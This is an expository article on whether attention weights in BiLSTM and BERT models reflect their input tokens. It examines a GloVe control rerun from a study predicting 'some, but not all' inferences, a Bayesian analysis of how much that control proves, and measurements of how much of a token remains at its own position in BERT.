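# Static word embeddings as a control for whether attention weights reflect the input tokens

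## What an attention weight is attached to

Attention is a component of neural networks that process language. It combines vectors, one for each position in a text, into a weighted sum, and the network computes new weights for every text. Each *attention weight* sets how much the vector at one position contributes to the sum. The weights are never negative, and those in one sum add up to 1. Since every position also has a word (or a piece of a word), researchers often print the weights as a heat map over the text and take the darkest words to be the ones the model relied on.

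However, the vectors those weights apply to seldom represent single words alone, because by the time a network applies attention, the vector at one word's position may hold information from many other words. One check, called a *static-embedding control*, is to repeat the analysis with word vectors that are the same in every sentence and see whether the pattern of weights persists. The control's usefulness depends on where in the network the vectors pick up their context.

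### From tokens to vectors

A language network receives text as a sequence of *tokens*, units from a fixed vocabulary. The language model BERT (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) has a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens. Many are whole words, others are pieces of rarer words, and a few are markers that stand for no word, such as the one at the start of every input and the one that separates two texts. So even before the network adds context, a weight on a token is not always a weight on a word. In *What Does BERT Look At?* (2019), Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues found that about 8% of the words in their data split into several tokens. To get weights between words, they added up the weights going to a word's pieces and averaged the weights coming from them.

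The network then looks up a vector for each token. A *static embedding* is a vector that depends only on the word. The main example here is GloVe, from Pennington, Socher and Manning (2014), in *GloVe*, which learns its vectors from counts of how often words occur near each other. In a corpus of 6 billion tokens, "solid" was 8.9 times as likely to occur near "ice" as near "steam", and "gas" about a twelfth as likely. For "water", which goes with both, and "fashion", which goes with neither, the ratio was close to 1. Pennington and colleagues argued from such ratios to a model in which the dot product of two vectors approximates the logarithm of a count:

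$$w_i^\top \tilde{w}_j + b_i + \tilde{b}_j \approx \log X_{ij}$$

Here $X_{ij}$ is the number of times word $j$ occurs in the context of word $i$, $w_i$ is the vector for word $i$, $\tilde{w}_j$ is a second vector for word $j$, used when it is a context word, and the $b$ terms are adjustable constants. Training minimises the squared error over all pairs of words. Each pair's squared error is multiplied by a factor that is zero for pairs that never occur together, grows with the count, and levels off at a count of 100, so that very frequent pairs do not dominate.

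The co-occurrence counts cover the whole corpus, so each word gets one vector, and "bank" has the same vector in "river bank" and "savings bank". The vector for "ice" reflects the words that appear near "ice" across billions of tokens, but it contains no information about which other words are in the current sentence, which is the property the control needs.

A *contextual representation* is a vector for a position that also depends on the other words in the input. In an example from Ethayarajh (2019), *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, a model has not contextualised "dog" if it gives the word the same vector in a sentence about a dog running on a road and one about a dog trying to get bacon off its back. Ethayarajh measured three language models, ELMo, BERT and GPT-2, and corrected for the tendency of all the vectors in these models to point in similar directions.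 On average, the best single static vector could account for less than 5% of the variance in a word's contextual vectors. The vectors for "the", "of" and "to" were among those that varied most, although these words hardly have several senses. The 5% figure measures how much a word's vectors vary between sentences, not how much information about the word they retain.

### Two kinds of attention

The part of a model that turns word vectors into contextual ones, before attention is applied, is the *encoder*. The vector that a network holds at one position after some layer of processing is a *hidden state*. In the classifiers that started the debate over attention, the encoder was usually a BiLSTM, a pair of recurrent networks that pass along the sentence one token at a time in opposite directions. Lin, Feng and colleagues (2017), in *A Structured Self-attentive Sentence Embedding*, write it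 as

$$\overrightarrow{h_t} = \mathrm{LSTM}(w_t, \overrightarrow{h_{t-1}}), \qquad \overleftarrow{h_t} = \mathrm{LSTM}(w_t, \overleftarrow{h_{t+1}})$$

and join the two results into one hidden state $h_t$. The word vectors $w_t$ are independent of each other until this step. After it, the forward half of $h_t$ can carry information from any word to the left, and the backward half from any word to the right. Static embeddings go in and contextual representations come out.

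*Attention pooling* is a single attention layer on top of such an encoder. It averages the hidden states of a text into one vector, from which the model makes its prediction. In the form that Bastings and Filippova (2020) give in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, with the weighted sum added, it reads

$$e_i = v^\top \tanh(W_h h_i + W_q q), \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{\exp e_i}{\sum_k \exp e_k}, \qquad m = \sum_i \alpha_i h_i$$

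The model gives each hidden state a score $e_i$, uses the *softmax* function to turn the scores into positive weights $\alpha_i$ that sum to 1, and adds up the hidden states in those proportions. The query vector $q$ represents the information being sought, such as a question about the text. When there is only one text and no question, $q$ is either a fixed vector learned in training or is omitted.

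*Self-attention* is the attention inside a transformer, the architecture that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) proposed in *Attention Is All You Need* and on which BERT rests. Every position now has a query of its own. Three learned matrices turn each hidden state $h_i$ into a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$, and then

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i^\top k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_l \exp(q_i^\top k_l / \sqrt{d})}, \qquad o_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j$$

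where $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. Dividing by its square root keeps the dot products from growing so large that training stalls. Position $i$ thus receives a mixture of the values at all positions, in proportion to how well their keys match its query. One such set of matrices is a *head*, and a layer runs several heads side by side. The layer adds the result to the vector that was already at position $i$ (the *residual connection*), and a small network then processes each position separately. The sums ignore word order, so the model also adds a vector for the position to each token's embedding at the start. BERT's input vectors therefore differ from place to place for the same word, but they do not yet depend on the other words.

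Pooling and self-attention both use a softmax and a weighted sum, but otherwise have little in common that matters here. Pooling happens once, after the encoder and next to the prediction, and in its simplest form it yields one set of weights per text. Self-attention is how the encoder mixes information between positions. The smaller version of BERT has 12 layers of 12 heads, so a text of 20 tokens produces 144 × 20 = 2,880 sets of weights. Only the weights in the first layer fall on vectors that stand for single tokens, because later layers receive vectors that have already been mixed. In BERT a position can draw on both sides, while in the GPT models it can draw only on what is to its left, so its hidden state cannot contain information from later tokens. Clark and colleagues found that most of BERT's heads put little weight on the current token, but the residual connection can still preserve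 much of a position's own vector. The names can be confusing, since Lin and colleagues call their pooling layer "self-attention".

### The token reading and the objection to it

Under the *token reading*, an attention weight on position $i$ is a weight on the input token at that position, the *co-indexed token*. This reading dates back to *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014), which introduced attention over the hidden states of a bidirectional recurrent encoder and treated each weight as the probability that an output word translates a given source word. Lin and colleagues first describe their weights, accurately, as the contribution of each hidden state, but a few lines later they say the weights show which words the sentence vector takes into account. Clark and colleagues say a weight has a clear meaning, "how much a particular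 word will be weighted" in computing the next representation.

The objection starts from a point Bahdanau and colleagues make themselves, that each hidden state in their model contains information about the whole input, with a strong focus on the words around its position. When their model translated "the man" as "l' homme", it put weight on both "the" and "man" in producing "l'". They saw this as a virtue, because the form of the French article depends on the noun. But the backward network had read "man" before it reached "the", so the hidden state at "the" could have carried the information about the noun by itself. The model could therefore have put all the weight on "the" and still used "man" just as much.

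Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, found that attention weights in BiLSTM models agreed poorly with other measures of word importance. They suspected that this was because the model computes attention over hidden states that every word may influence, while researchers present the weights against the original words. For transformers, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, object that attention is between "mixtures of multiple words". The sharpest version of the objection came from an anonymous reviewer of *Harnessing the linguistic signal to predict scalar inferences* (Schuster, Chen and Degen, 2019), who pointed out that BERT's output vector at position $i$ might hold very little information about token $i$. Schuster, Chen and Degen responded by rerunning the analysis with GloVe.

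The token reading still has some support. Recurrent networks represent recent inputs best, so Bahdanau and colleagues expected each hidden state to focus on the words around its own position, and many of their alignments look right to a reader of both languages. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, also remark that a hidden state typically depends noticeably on its own input word. The dispute is therefore over the amount of *mixing*, which is how much information spreads from one token into the vectors at other positions.

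To see how mixing can mislead, suppose a text has three tokens and each hidden state is a mix of the three token vectors in known proportions.

| | Pooling weight | Share of token 1 | Share of token 2 | Share of token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden state 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Hidden state 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Hidden state 3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Share in the pooled vector | | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.24 |

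Token 1 contributes to all three hidden states, so its share of the pooled vector is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.26. The same calculation gives 0.50 for token 2 and 0.24 for token 3. A heat map of the attention weights would show token 1 darkest, at 0.7, but half of the pooled vector comes from token 2, whose position has a weight of only 0.2. If there is no encoder and the hidden states are static vectors, each contains only its own token, so the shares equal the weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. With an encoder, the shares can differ from the weights even if the input vectors are static.

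Mixing does not reverse the order if it is even. If every hidden state held 0.4 of its own token and 0.3 of each of the others, the shares would be 0.37, 0.32 and 0.31, much flatter than the weights but in the same order. The order changes in the table because token 2 dominates the hidden state at position 1 as well as its own. A few influential words that spread into their neighbours would distort a heat map more than even mixing would.

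This is only an illustration, because real networks are not linear. The gates of an LSTM and the processing between attention layers in a transformer do not blend vectors in fixed proportions. A word like "not" may change what its neighbours contribute without adding much of its own. The attention weights also depend on the hidden states, so changing one token can shift the weights on all positions.

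### Three questions that are easy to run together

**Does position $i$ still represent token $i$?** This question concerns only the hidden states, not how the model uses them. Brunner and colleagues distinguish whether the token can be recovered from the vector from how much of the vector comes from that token. They found that in BERT, a hidden state may preserve enough to identify its token even though most of its content comes from elsewhere. Using static vectors without an encoder guarantees that position $i$ represents token $i$, but only in the model that uses them.

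**Does the weight on position $i$ affect the output?** Jain and Wallace kept the hidden states fixed, shuffled the weights of each text over its positions 100 times, and recorded the median change in the prediction. In one hostile film review, where "waste" stood out in the heat map, the model's score for a positive verdict was 0.01, and shuffling moved it by a median of 0.006. They could also construct very different weights that left the score at 0.01. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained classifiers with uniform weights. On a news-topic task, the F1 score, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1, was 0.960 with uniform weights and 0.964 with learned weights. On a task of detecting diabetes from hospital discharge summaries, uniform weights lowered F1 from 0.775 to 0.706, so the answer depends on the task. Mixing may partly explain the small effects, because when all hidden states hold much the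 same information, it hardly matters which of them gets the weight.

In transformers there is also a purely algebraic reason. A head in the smaller BERT outputs vectors of 64 numbers, and Brunner and colleagues proved that once a text has more than 65 tokens, there are in general infinitely many sets of valid weights that give exactly the same output. Some large weights also have very little effect. More than half of the attention in BERT's layers 6 to 10 goes to the separator token, but Clark and colleagues found that small changes in those weights barely alter the model's predictions. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studied language models instructed not to use a given word. The average weight on the forbidden word in the instruction was nearly the same when the models obeyed as when they failed (0.012 and 0.011). The paper calls attention weights a "routing" signal and warns against treating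 them as direct evidence that a model uses the information.

**Does token $i$ affect the output?** Readers of a heat map usually want to know this, and the answer can differ from the answers to the other two questions. In the three-token example, token 2 affects the pooled vector most, although its position gets little weight. Conversely, a token may remain unmixed at its position and get a heavy weight, yet not affect the prediction because the final layer discards its contribution. Bastings and Filippova therefore recommend *saliency* methods, which cover the whole path from the input word to the prediction. Leave-one-out methods delete a word, or set its vector to zero, and record the change in the output. Gradient methods compute how the output responds to a very small change in the word's vector, and some multiply that response by the vector itself.

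Saliency methods also have faults. Deleting a word to measure its effect may produce a text unlike anything in the training data, and the prediction may change for that reason alone. One score per token also cannot show that "not" matters in a review only because "good" comes after it.

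## The GloVe rerun in a study of "some" and "not all"

People who hear "Chris ate some of the cookies" usually conclude that Chris did not eat all of them, although the sentence would still be true if Chris had. Linguists call this a *scalar inference* because "some" and "all" are weaker and stronger terms on a scale, and choosing the weaker one suggests that the stronger one does not apply. The inference is stronger from "some of the cookies" than from "some cookies". Schuster and colleagues asked whether a neural network could learn such differences from the wording of an utterance, and used attention weights as one of three ways to examine what it had learned.

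### The ratings

On the traditional view, the inference from "some" to "not all" arises by default, and only unusual contexts cancel it. Degen (2015) tested this view in *Investigating the distribution of some (but not all) implicatures*, using Switchboard, a corpus of telephone conversations between strangers. Degen extracted 1,748 phrases with "some" and excluded those whose grammar could not support the inference, such as "some list", and those in which "some" stood alone. That left 1,363 cases. The later study counts 1,362 unique utterances.

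The 243 participants saw each utterance below the ten that came before it in the conversation. They rated how similar it was, on a scale from 1 to 7, to a copy shown next to it with "but not all" inserted after "some". If the speaker already meant "not all", adding the words should change little, so a high rating indicates a strong inference. Most utterances received ten ratings. Degen acknowledges that a low rating may partly reflect the oddness of phrases like "some, but not all, planning".

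Of the ratings, 44.7% were above the midpoint of the scale and 46.6% were below it, whereas the default view predicts that they bunch at the top. "I sold some of them" averaged 6.8, and "That would take some planning" averaged 1.4. Much of this variation was systematic. Ratings were higher when the phrase was *partitive* ("some of them"), when it was the subject of the sentence, and when the speakers had already mentioned the things in question. They were slightly lower when the noun had a modifier. They also rose with the strength of "some", which Degen measured separately by asking how much removing "some" changed the meaning.

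Degen had coded these cues by hand or taken them from existing annotations. A network that predicted the ratings from raw text would have to learn the cues, or something equivalent, by itself.

### The model

Schuster and colleagues split the utterances at random into 954 for training and 408 for testing. Their model turns the tokens into vectors using either pretrained GloVe embeddings or one of two pretrained contextual language models, ELMo and BERT. A two-layer BiLSTM reads these vectors, attention pooling averages its top hidden states into one vector, and a final layer turns that vector into a predicted rating. With BERT, the text therefore passes through two encoders before the pooling layer assigns weights. They do not analyze BERT's own attention heads.

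The researchers chose a configuration by cross-validation. They divided the training utterances into five parts and repeatedly trained on four and tested on the fifth. Attention pooling gave better predictions than the BiLSTM's final state alone. ELMo and BERT did better than GloVe, and their higher layers did better than their lower ones. Schuster and colleagues took this as a sign that it helps if a word's vector already reflects the other words in the utterance. The best configuration used BERT-large, which has 24 layers and vectors of 1,024 numbers.

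On the 408 test utterances, this model's predictions correlated with the mean human ratings at r = 0.78. For comparison, resampling the human ratings gave about 0.93. The model rarely predicted ratings below 2 or above 6, although people did give them.

Adding the preceding conversation to the input did not help the model, even though the raters had seen it. To test whether they had used it, the researchers collected new ratings from 680 people who saw only the utterance. These ratings had a correlation of just 0.68 with the original ones and clustered nearer the middle of the scale. So people do use the conversation, which the model had failed to do.

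### Three patterns in the attention weights

A correlation of 0.78 does not show how the model makes its predictions. Since most of the known cues are in or near the phrase with "some", Schuster and colleagues expected the pooling layer to put most of its weight there. They tested this in three ways.

They first compared the average weight on "some" at each position in the utterance with the average weight on other words at that position. Matching by position matters because early positions generally receive more weight, partly because short utterances have fewer tokens to share it. "Some" received much more weight than other tokens throughout. Degen (2019) plotted these averages in a talk on the project, *Harnessing the richness of the linguistic signal to predict pragmatic inferences*, on an axis that runs to 0.3. An even spread over 20 tokens would give each a weight of 0.05.

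To look at the rest of the phrase, the researchers set the weight on "some" to zero and rescaled the other weights to add up to 1. English subjects usually come early, so if the model favours words near "some", early positions should get more weight when the phrase is the subject, and late positions more when it is not. Both predictions held in the 1,028 utterances of up to 30 tokens. The length limit also happened to equalise the average length of the two groups, and a difference in length would have distorted the comparison.

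The last comparison, on the partitive, found that "of" received more weight in "some of" than elsewhere. Because this could again reflect differences in length, the researchers repeated the comparison on the 128 utterances with at least two instances of "of", rescaling the weights so that those on "of" added up to 1 within each utterance. "Of" still received more weight in "some of". They concluded that the model had learned to connect the partitive with a stronger inference.

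### Evidence from the predictions

The other two analyses did not use attention weights. In a regression, Schuster and colleagues first predicted the human ratings from Degen's cues, then added the network's predictions as another variable. If the network has learned to use a cue, its predictions should account for some of the variation in ratings that the cue had explained, and the cue's coefficient should shrink. To use all the utterances without testing the network on its own training data, they divided the data into six parts and predicted the ratings in each part with a network trained on the other five.

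Most of the coefficients shrank. The network's predictions accounted for most of what the partitive, subjecthood and modification had explained. They also accounted for much of the effect of the strength of "some", though no single word in the utterance marks that strength. Schuster and colleagues suggest that strong and weak "some" occur in different contexts, and that the pretrained vectors reflect this difference.

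A regression on natural speech cannot fully separate the effect of a cue from the effects of other features that tend to occur with it. The researchers therefore wrote 25 sentences and made 32 versions of each, 800 in all. One set included "Some farmers milked the brown goats" and "Some of the farmers milked the brown goats", as well as versions in the passive, with "some" in the object, and with and without modifiers. The network's predicted ratings were higher for partitives and subjects and lower for modified nouns, in line with the human data. The network had been trained on transcripts full of false starts, but it showed these effects on clean written sentences too.

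Such minimal pairs test whether a token affects the output, and unlike deletion, they compare two normal English sentences. The partitive versions add not just "of" but "of the", so part of the effect may come from "the". But the result holds regardless of where in the network the information travels.

### The objection and the reply

The first version of the paper, from 2019, presented the three attention patterns without a control. In a footnote to the version published at a computational linguistics conference in July 2020, Schuster and colleagues answer the anonymous reviewer's objection that BERT's output at a position may hold little information about the token there. If so, a large weight at the position of "some" or "of" would reveal little about the word itself.

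The researchers reran the attention analysis with a model that used GloVe in place of BERT and found the same qualitative patterns. They still advised caution and recommended using attention weights only alongside other analyses.

The argument behind this reply is reasonable. A GloVe vector contains no information about the current sentence, so BERT's mixing cannot explain anything the GloVe model does. If the patterns had depended on BERT moving information to unexpected positions, they might well have disappeared in the GloVe rerun. A weaker form of the token reading would also have been enough for Schuster and colleagues, in which the weight near "some" reflects information from the phrase around it, even if neighbouring words have exchanged some of that information.

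The argument still relies on two inferences, one from the GloVe model's weights to the BERT model's weights and another from the BERT model's weights to the tokens, and both are weaker than they appear.

### The context that remains

The rerun removes one of the two encoders but keeps the two-layer BiLSTM, which processes the GloVe vectors before the pooling layer assigns its weights. The second BiLSTM layer reads the combined states of the first, so even its left-to-right half receives information about words further to the right. The vector at "some" can therefore reflect "of the cookies" and, in principle, every other word in the utterance.

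Other researchers had already raised the problem with this design. *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks* (2019) reuses the architecture of Jain and Wallace and of Wiegreffe and Pinter, which it describes as a bidirectional recurrent encoder that turns GloVe vectors into contextualised representations before attention. Anyone who accepts Jain and Wallace's objection to such encoders has the same reason to distrust the attention weights in the GloVe rerun.

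The pooling layer scores each position from the vector at that position alone. If it worked directly on GloVe vectors, two instances of "of" in one utterance would have identical vectors, and therefore identical scores and weights. After rescaling, each would get exactly 0.5, whether or not it followed "some". Any difference between them has to come from context in the hidden states. So if the GloVe model also put more weight on the partitive "of", its encoder must have mixed the static input vectors into contextual hidden states.

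The argument is less strict for "some" but supports the same conclusion. Every utterance in the dataset contains "some", so the word by itself cannot distinguish an utterance rated 1.4 from one rated 6.8. If the state at "some" held only the static vector, a heavy weight there would add much the same vector to every sum. That would still be of some use, because the size of the weight would vary with the scores of the other words. But training a network to predict ratings is more likely to produce a heavy weight at "some" if the state there describes the words around it, such as whether "of" comes next.

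Schuster and colleagues consider a similar possibility in another footnote. Because earlier research had shown that contextual vectors can reveal a word's grammatical role, they suppose that the vectors of words in a subject phrase encode that the phrase is a subject, and that this may be another reason the pooling layer puts weight on them. If so, part of the weight on "some people" comes from this grammatical information rather than from the words themselves. A BiLSTM on top of GloVe could learn to encode the same information at the same positions.

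*Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026), a study of the small language model Llama 3.2-1B, offers a general reason why this might happen at function words. It hypothesises that frequent words and words with vague meanings carry little information by themselves and therefore absorb more from their context. "Some" and "of" are both frequent and vague, and Ethayarajh had already found that the vectors for "of" were among those that varied most between sentences. The parallel is loose, because each position in Llama draws only on the words to its left, while BERT and a BiLSTM can also use later words.

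A more direct test would be to examine the hidden states. *Spying on your neighbors* (2020) describes how to probe the vector of one word for information about the others. In "The lawyer questioned the judge", for example, one can test how well the vector for "questioned" predicts properties of "lawyer". Here, a simple classifier would receive only the hidden state at "some" and predict whether the phrase was partitive or a subject. If it succeeded with both the BERT and GloVe models, the phrase's features would be available at "some" in each, and greater attention weight on that position in both models would no longer favour the token reading. Success would not prove that the pooling layer uses those features, because a classifier can find information that the rest of the network does not use.

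### One model as evidence about another

Even a rerun with no mixing at all would involve a different model. Replacing BERT's vectors with GloVe's means retraining the BiLSTM, the pooling layer and the output layer from scratch, on inputs with 100 numbers per word instead of BERT-large's 1,024. The new attention weights show what one network learned to do with GloVe vectors. Drawing conclusions about the BERT model from them requires assuming that two networks with the same pattern of weights have it for the same reason. Even two networks that differ only in their random starting values may distribute attention differently after training.

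The two models also differed in accuracy. Schuster and colleagues state that contextual vectors did better than GloVe's, but they show GloVe's results only as learning curves in an appendix, without exact figures. *Probing the Pragmatic Information Encoded in Neural Networks' Word Embedding Space* (Chen, 2019), a thesis from an earlier stage of the project, concludes that the pretrained vectors already encode at least some of the information needed to predict the ratings. If BERT's vectors encode more of this information than GloVe's, that may explain why the BERT model was more accurate.

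In the reported patterns, the two models put their attention weight in the same places, yet one predicts better. These patterns therefore don't explain the difference in performance, which may well come from what the vectors contain. This is a problem for the rerun because the reviewer's objection was also about the vectors' content, and two models' weights can match even when the vectors they multiply are very different.

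The footnote also gives no measure of how closely the two models' weights agreed. "The same qualitative patterns" could mean anything from nearly identical weights to a similar ordering of a few averages. Two models can have the same average weight and still disagree about individual utterances. For example, if the BERT model puts 0.5 and 0.1 on "some" in two utterances, and the GloVe model puts 0.1 and 0.5, both average 0.3.

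Researchers could already measure agreement between training runs at the time. *Explainable Authorship Verification in Social Media via Attention-based Similarity Learning* (2019) compared the attention weights from several runs using Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 if two rankings put every pair of items in the same order and −1 if they put every pair in opposite orders. The runs agreed closely, and the paper took this as support for reading the weights as signs of linguistic importance. High agreement between runs rules out chance as an explanation of a pattern, but the weights can still mislead if every run mixes information in the same way.

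For "some", one could sum BERT's weights over the pieces of each word, compute $\tau$ between the BERT and GloVe weights within each utterance, and average over utterances. The natural baseline is the same average for two separately trained BERT models. If the two averages were about equal, the BERT and GloVe weights would match as closely as this comparison could show.

### How much a match is worth

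Evidence favours one explanation over another to the extent that it was more likely under the first. Let $T$ stand for the claim that the weight on "some" in the BERT model reflects the token "some", and let $M$ stand for a match between the two models' patterns. Bayes' rule then gives

$$\frac{P(T \mid M)}{P(\text{not } T \mid M)} = \frac{P(T)}{P(\text{not } T)} \times \frac{P(M \mid T)}{P(M \mid \text{not } T)}$$

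The last fraction is the *likelihood ratio*. A value of 1 means the match does not change the odds, and a large value means the match strongly supports the token reading.

The token reading could be false in at least two ways. BERT may have moved the information before the BiLSTM received it, or the BiLSTM may have gathered it at "some". The table lists invented probabilities for these two explanations and the token reading. For simplicity, the three are assumed to be mutually exclusive.

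| Explanation of the weight on "some" in the BERT model | Probability before the rerun | Chance of a match | Probability after a match | Probability after a mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It reflects the token "some" | 0.50 | 0.9 | 0.58 | 0.22 |
| BERT's layers moved the information | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.13 | 0.67 |
| The BiLSTM gathered the information there | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.29 | 0.11 |

If the weight reflects the token, the GloVe model will probably show the same pattern, but it might not because it is less accurate, so the probability of a match is set at 0.9. If BERT's layers are responsible, a match is less likely but still possible, because the new BiLSTM may learn a similar arrangement. If the BiLSTM is responsible, a match is just as likely as if the weight reflects the token, because the rerun also has a BiLSTM.

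The two explanations on which the token reading fails start out equally probable, so the probability of a match if the token reading is false is (0.4 + 0.9) / 2 = 0.65. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.9 / 0.65, or about 1.4, which raises the probability of the token reading from 0.50 to 0.58. The starting value of 0.50 is generous because every utterance contains "some".

The rerun does better against the reviewer's specific objection. The probability that BERT's layers moved the information falls by about half, from 0.25 to 0.13. But the probability that the BiLSTM gathered it rises slightly, from 0.25 to 0.29. This part of the result does not depend much on the invented numbers. Whenever a match is equally likely under the BiLSTM explanation and the token reading, observing one cannot change the odds between them, no matter how many times anyone repeats the experiment.

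A mismatch would have been more informative in this example. It would have lowered the probability of the token reading to 0.22 and made BERT's mixing the leading explanation at 0.67. These results depend more on the assumed numbers, because a mismatch could have other causes. The GloVe model might have missed a cue that BERT's vectors make easy to find, or learned an equally good strategy with different weights. The less accurate the GloVe model, the less a mismatch would count against the token reading, because a mismatch would be more likely even if that reading were true. If the chance of a match under the token reading were 0.6 instead of 0.9 and the other numbers stayed the same, a mismatch would slightly raise the probability of the token reading, to 0.53, and a match would lower it to 0.48, so neither result would be strong evidence.

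### What the conclusion rests on

This weakness has little effect on the study's main claim, that the network learned the known cues to scalar inference. The regression and the minimal pairs support that claim without assuming that position $i$ represents token $i$. Without the attention analysis, the evidence that the partitive raises the predicted rating would be almost as strong.

The minimal pairs do not, however, validate the heat map. Suppose adding "of the" raises the prediction and "of" has a large attention weight. The information might still reach the output mainly through the state at "some", with the weight on "of" serving some other purpose. Agreement between the analyses shows that the network uses the cue, but not that it uses the cue at the position with the large weight. The advice to combine attention with other methods is sound, as long as the conclusion rests on the other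 methods.

In the 2019 version, Schuster and colleagues also hoped that such models might help linguists discover new cues, which experiments and corpus studies could then verify. Attention would matter more for this use, because nobody can code a regression variable or write minimal pairs for a cue that is still unknown. A heat map might suggest where to look, but mixing could make it highlight the wrong word. If the network had gathered the features of a whole phrase at "some", for instance, the map would highlight "some", which every utterance contains, and show little weight on the cue itself.

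### Later work on "or"

The same group soon applied the method to another scalar inference, from "or" to "not both". For *Predicting scalar inferences from "or" to "not both" using neural sentence encoders*, Li, Schuster and Degen (2021) collected ratings for 1,244 Switchboard sentences with "or". Their network again combined BERT, a BiLSTM and attention pooling, but it predicted the spread of ratings for each sentence as well as the mean. The predictions were much less accurate than for "some", with correlations of 0.466 for ratings on a seven-point scale and 0.391 for those on a slider.

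Li and colleagues relied on the regression and on comparisons of the predictions. They did not analyse the attention weights or train a GloVe version. The regression showed that the network was sensitive to "either", which strengthens the inference, and to contexts such as negation, which weaken it. For example, "I don't believe in drugs or alcohol" does not suggest that the speaker believes in one of them. These findings do not need a control for mixing, because they are not about which position the network draws on. In *Predicting Scalar Inference and Alternativehood With Neural Sentence Encoders*, a thesis on the same inference, Li (2021) went on to test whether BERT's word predictions could model which alternatives to "or" are available to a speaker.

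Neither the group nor anyone else appears to have published a repeat of the GloVe control on the "some" data. The project's public repository, *Implicature-Strength-Some*, includes the 954/408 split, 100-dimensional GloVe vectors and a run that combines GloVe with the BiLSTM and attention. Another researcher could use it to train several models of each kind and compare their attention weights on each utterance. This would show how closely the patterns match, but the weights would still be computed from the BiLSTM's output rather than directly from the word vectors.

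## How much of a token remains at its position in BERT

The objection to the token reading of BERT rests on the empirical claim that the vector at a position may hold little information about the token there. Brunner and colleagues tested this claim in a paper first posted in 2019 and published in 2020. They pointed out that many researchers had assumed the opposite. Some, including Clark and colleagues, drew attention weights as links between words. Others added up the weights on a position across layers, as if the position always stood for the same word, or looked for a word's properties in a hidden state without checking how much of the word remained in it.

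Their two main tests seem to give conflicting answers. In BERT's last layer, a simple linear map could match 93% of hidden states to the right input token. In the other test, the typical token accounted for only about a tenth of its own vector.

### Finding the token again

Brunner and colleagues used the smaller BERT, pretrained but not adapted to any task, and 408 examples from a paraphrase corpus. The examples contain 21,723 tokens, with between 26 and 92 in each. For every token, the researchers recorded the input vector $x_i$ and the hidden state $h_i^l$ at each layer $l$. On some of the examples they trained a map $g_l$ to turn hidden states back into input vectors. On the others they applied the map and searched for the closest input vector in the same example:

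$$\hat{k} = \arg\max_k \cos\big(g_l(h_i^l),\, x_k\big)$$

The token is *identifiable* if the search returns its own position, $\hat{k} = i$. Random guessing would succeed about 1.7% of the time.

Comparing hidden states directly with input vectors identified the input tokens well up to layer 4, after which the success rate fell steadily. A learned linear map raised the rate at the last layer to 93%, and a more flexible map with a hidden layer did about as well. The cosine, which compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths, worked better than ordinary distance, so Brunner and colleagues suspect that BERT encodes most of a token's identity in the direction of its vector.

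The way BERT encodes token identity also changes with depth. A map trained on layer 1 recovered fewer than 70% of the tokens at layers 11 and 12, whereas a map trained on layer 12 worked even better on most earlier layers. Maps trained to recover the token one, two or three positions away succeeded much less often than those trained to recover the token at the same position. This supports interpreting attention weights in terms of the input tokens, since a token is easier to recover from its own hidden state than from its neighbours'.

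The test is easier than it may sound, for two reasons. Picking one of 58 tokens, the average length of an example, takes about 6 bits of information, compared with about 15 for picking from BERT's vocabulary of 30,000. The input vectors also include BERT's position vectors, so the map might find the right candidate partly from its place in the text. Brunner and colleagues reply that, according to other research, BERT discards much of the position information after layer 3, yet tokens remain identifiable long after that. Position is therefore unlikely to explain the whole result, but searching among token vectors without position vectors would have been a cleaner test.

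### Measuring each token's contribution

To find out how much of a hidden state comes from each token, Brunner and colleagues introduced *Hidden Token Attribution*. It defines the contribution of input token $i$ to the hidden state at position $j$ in layer $l$ as

$$c_{i,j}^l = \frac{\left\lVert \partial h_j^l / \partial x_i \right\rVert_2}{\sum_k \left\lVert \partial h_j^l / \partial x_k \right\rVert_2}$$

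The derivative describes how the 768 numbers in $h_j^l$ respond to very small changes in the 768 numbers in $x_i$. The norm, written with double bars, gives the size of this response as a single number. Dividing by the total makes the contributions to each hidden state add up to 1. If a hidden state were a weighted sum of the token vectors, with fixed positive weights adding up to 1, the method would return those weights.

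| Layer | Median contribution of the token to its own hidden state | Tokens that are not the largest contributor to their own hidden state |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.6% | 0% |
| 6 | 14.4% | 18% |
| 12 | 10.7% | 30% |

The median token contributes 10.7% of its own vector, which is small but about six times the 1.7% that an even split among 58 tokens would give. For 70% of tokens, the token itself is still the largest single contributor to its vector. Most of the context comes from nearby words, although distant words contribute more in later layers than in early ones. On average, a weight on a position in BERT is therefore something like a weight on a stretch of text centred there.

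This would suit Schuster and colleagues, who mainly wanted to know whether the weights fell on or near the phrase with "some". But in the last layer, nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs keep a larger contribution from their own input than determiners, prepositions and pronouns do. "Some" is a determiner and "of" is a preposition, so treating a weight as a weight on the input token is least justified for the two words whose weights the study reported. The exact figures may differ for BERT-large, which the study used, and the study's BiLSTM mixed the vectors further.

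### How a token can be recoverable and contribute little

In the last layer, the search failed for only about 7% of tokens, although 30% were not the largest contributor to their own vector. The search therefore recovered at least 23% of tokens from vectors to which another token contributed more.

A hidden state with just two numbers shows how this can happen. Let $a$ be a number that identifies the token at the position, let $b$ be a number that identifies a neighbour, and let

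$$h = (0.1a,\; 0.9b)$$

Hidden Token Attribution gives the token a contribution of 0.1 and the neighbour 0.9, but a linear map can ignore the vector's second number, multiply the first by 10 and recover $a$ exactly. The contribution depends on how strongly the vector responds to the token, while recovery only requires that the map can separate the token's effect from the neighbour's.

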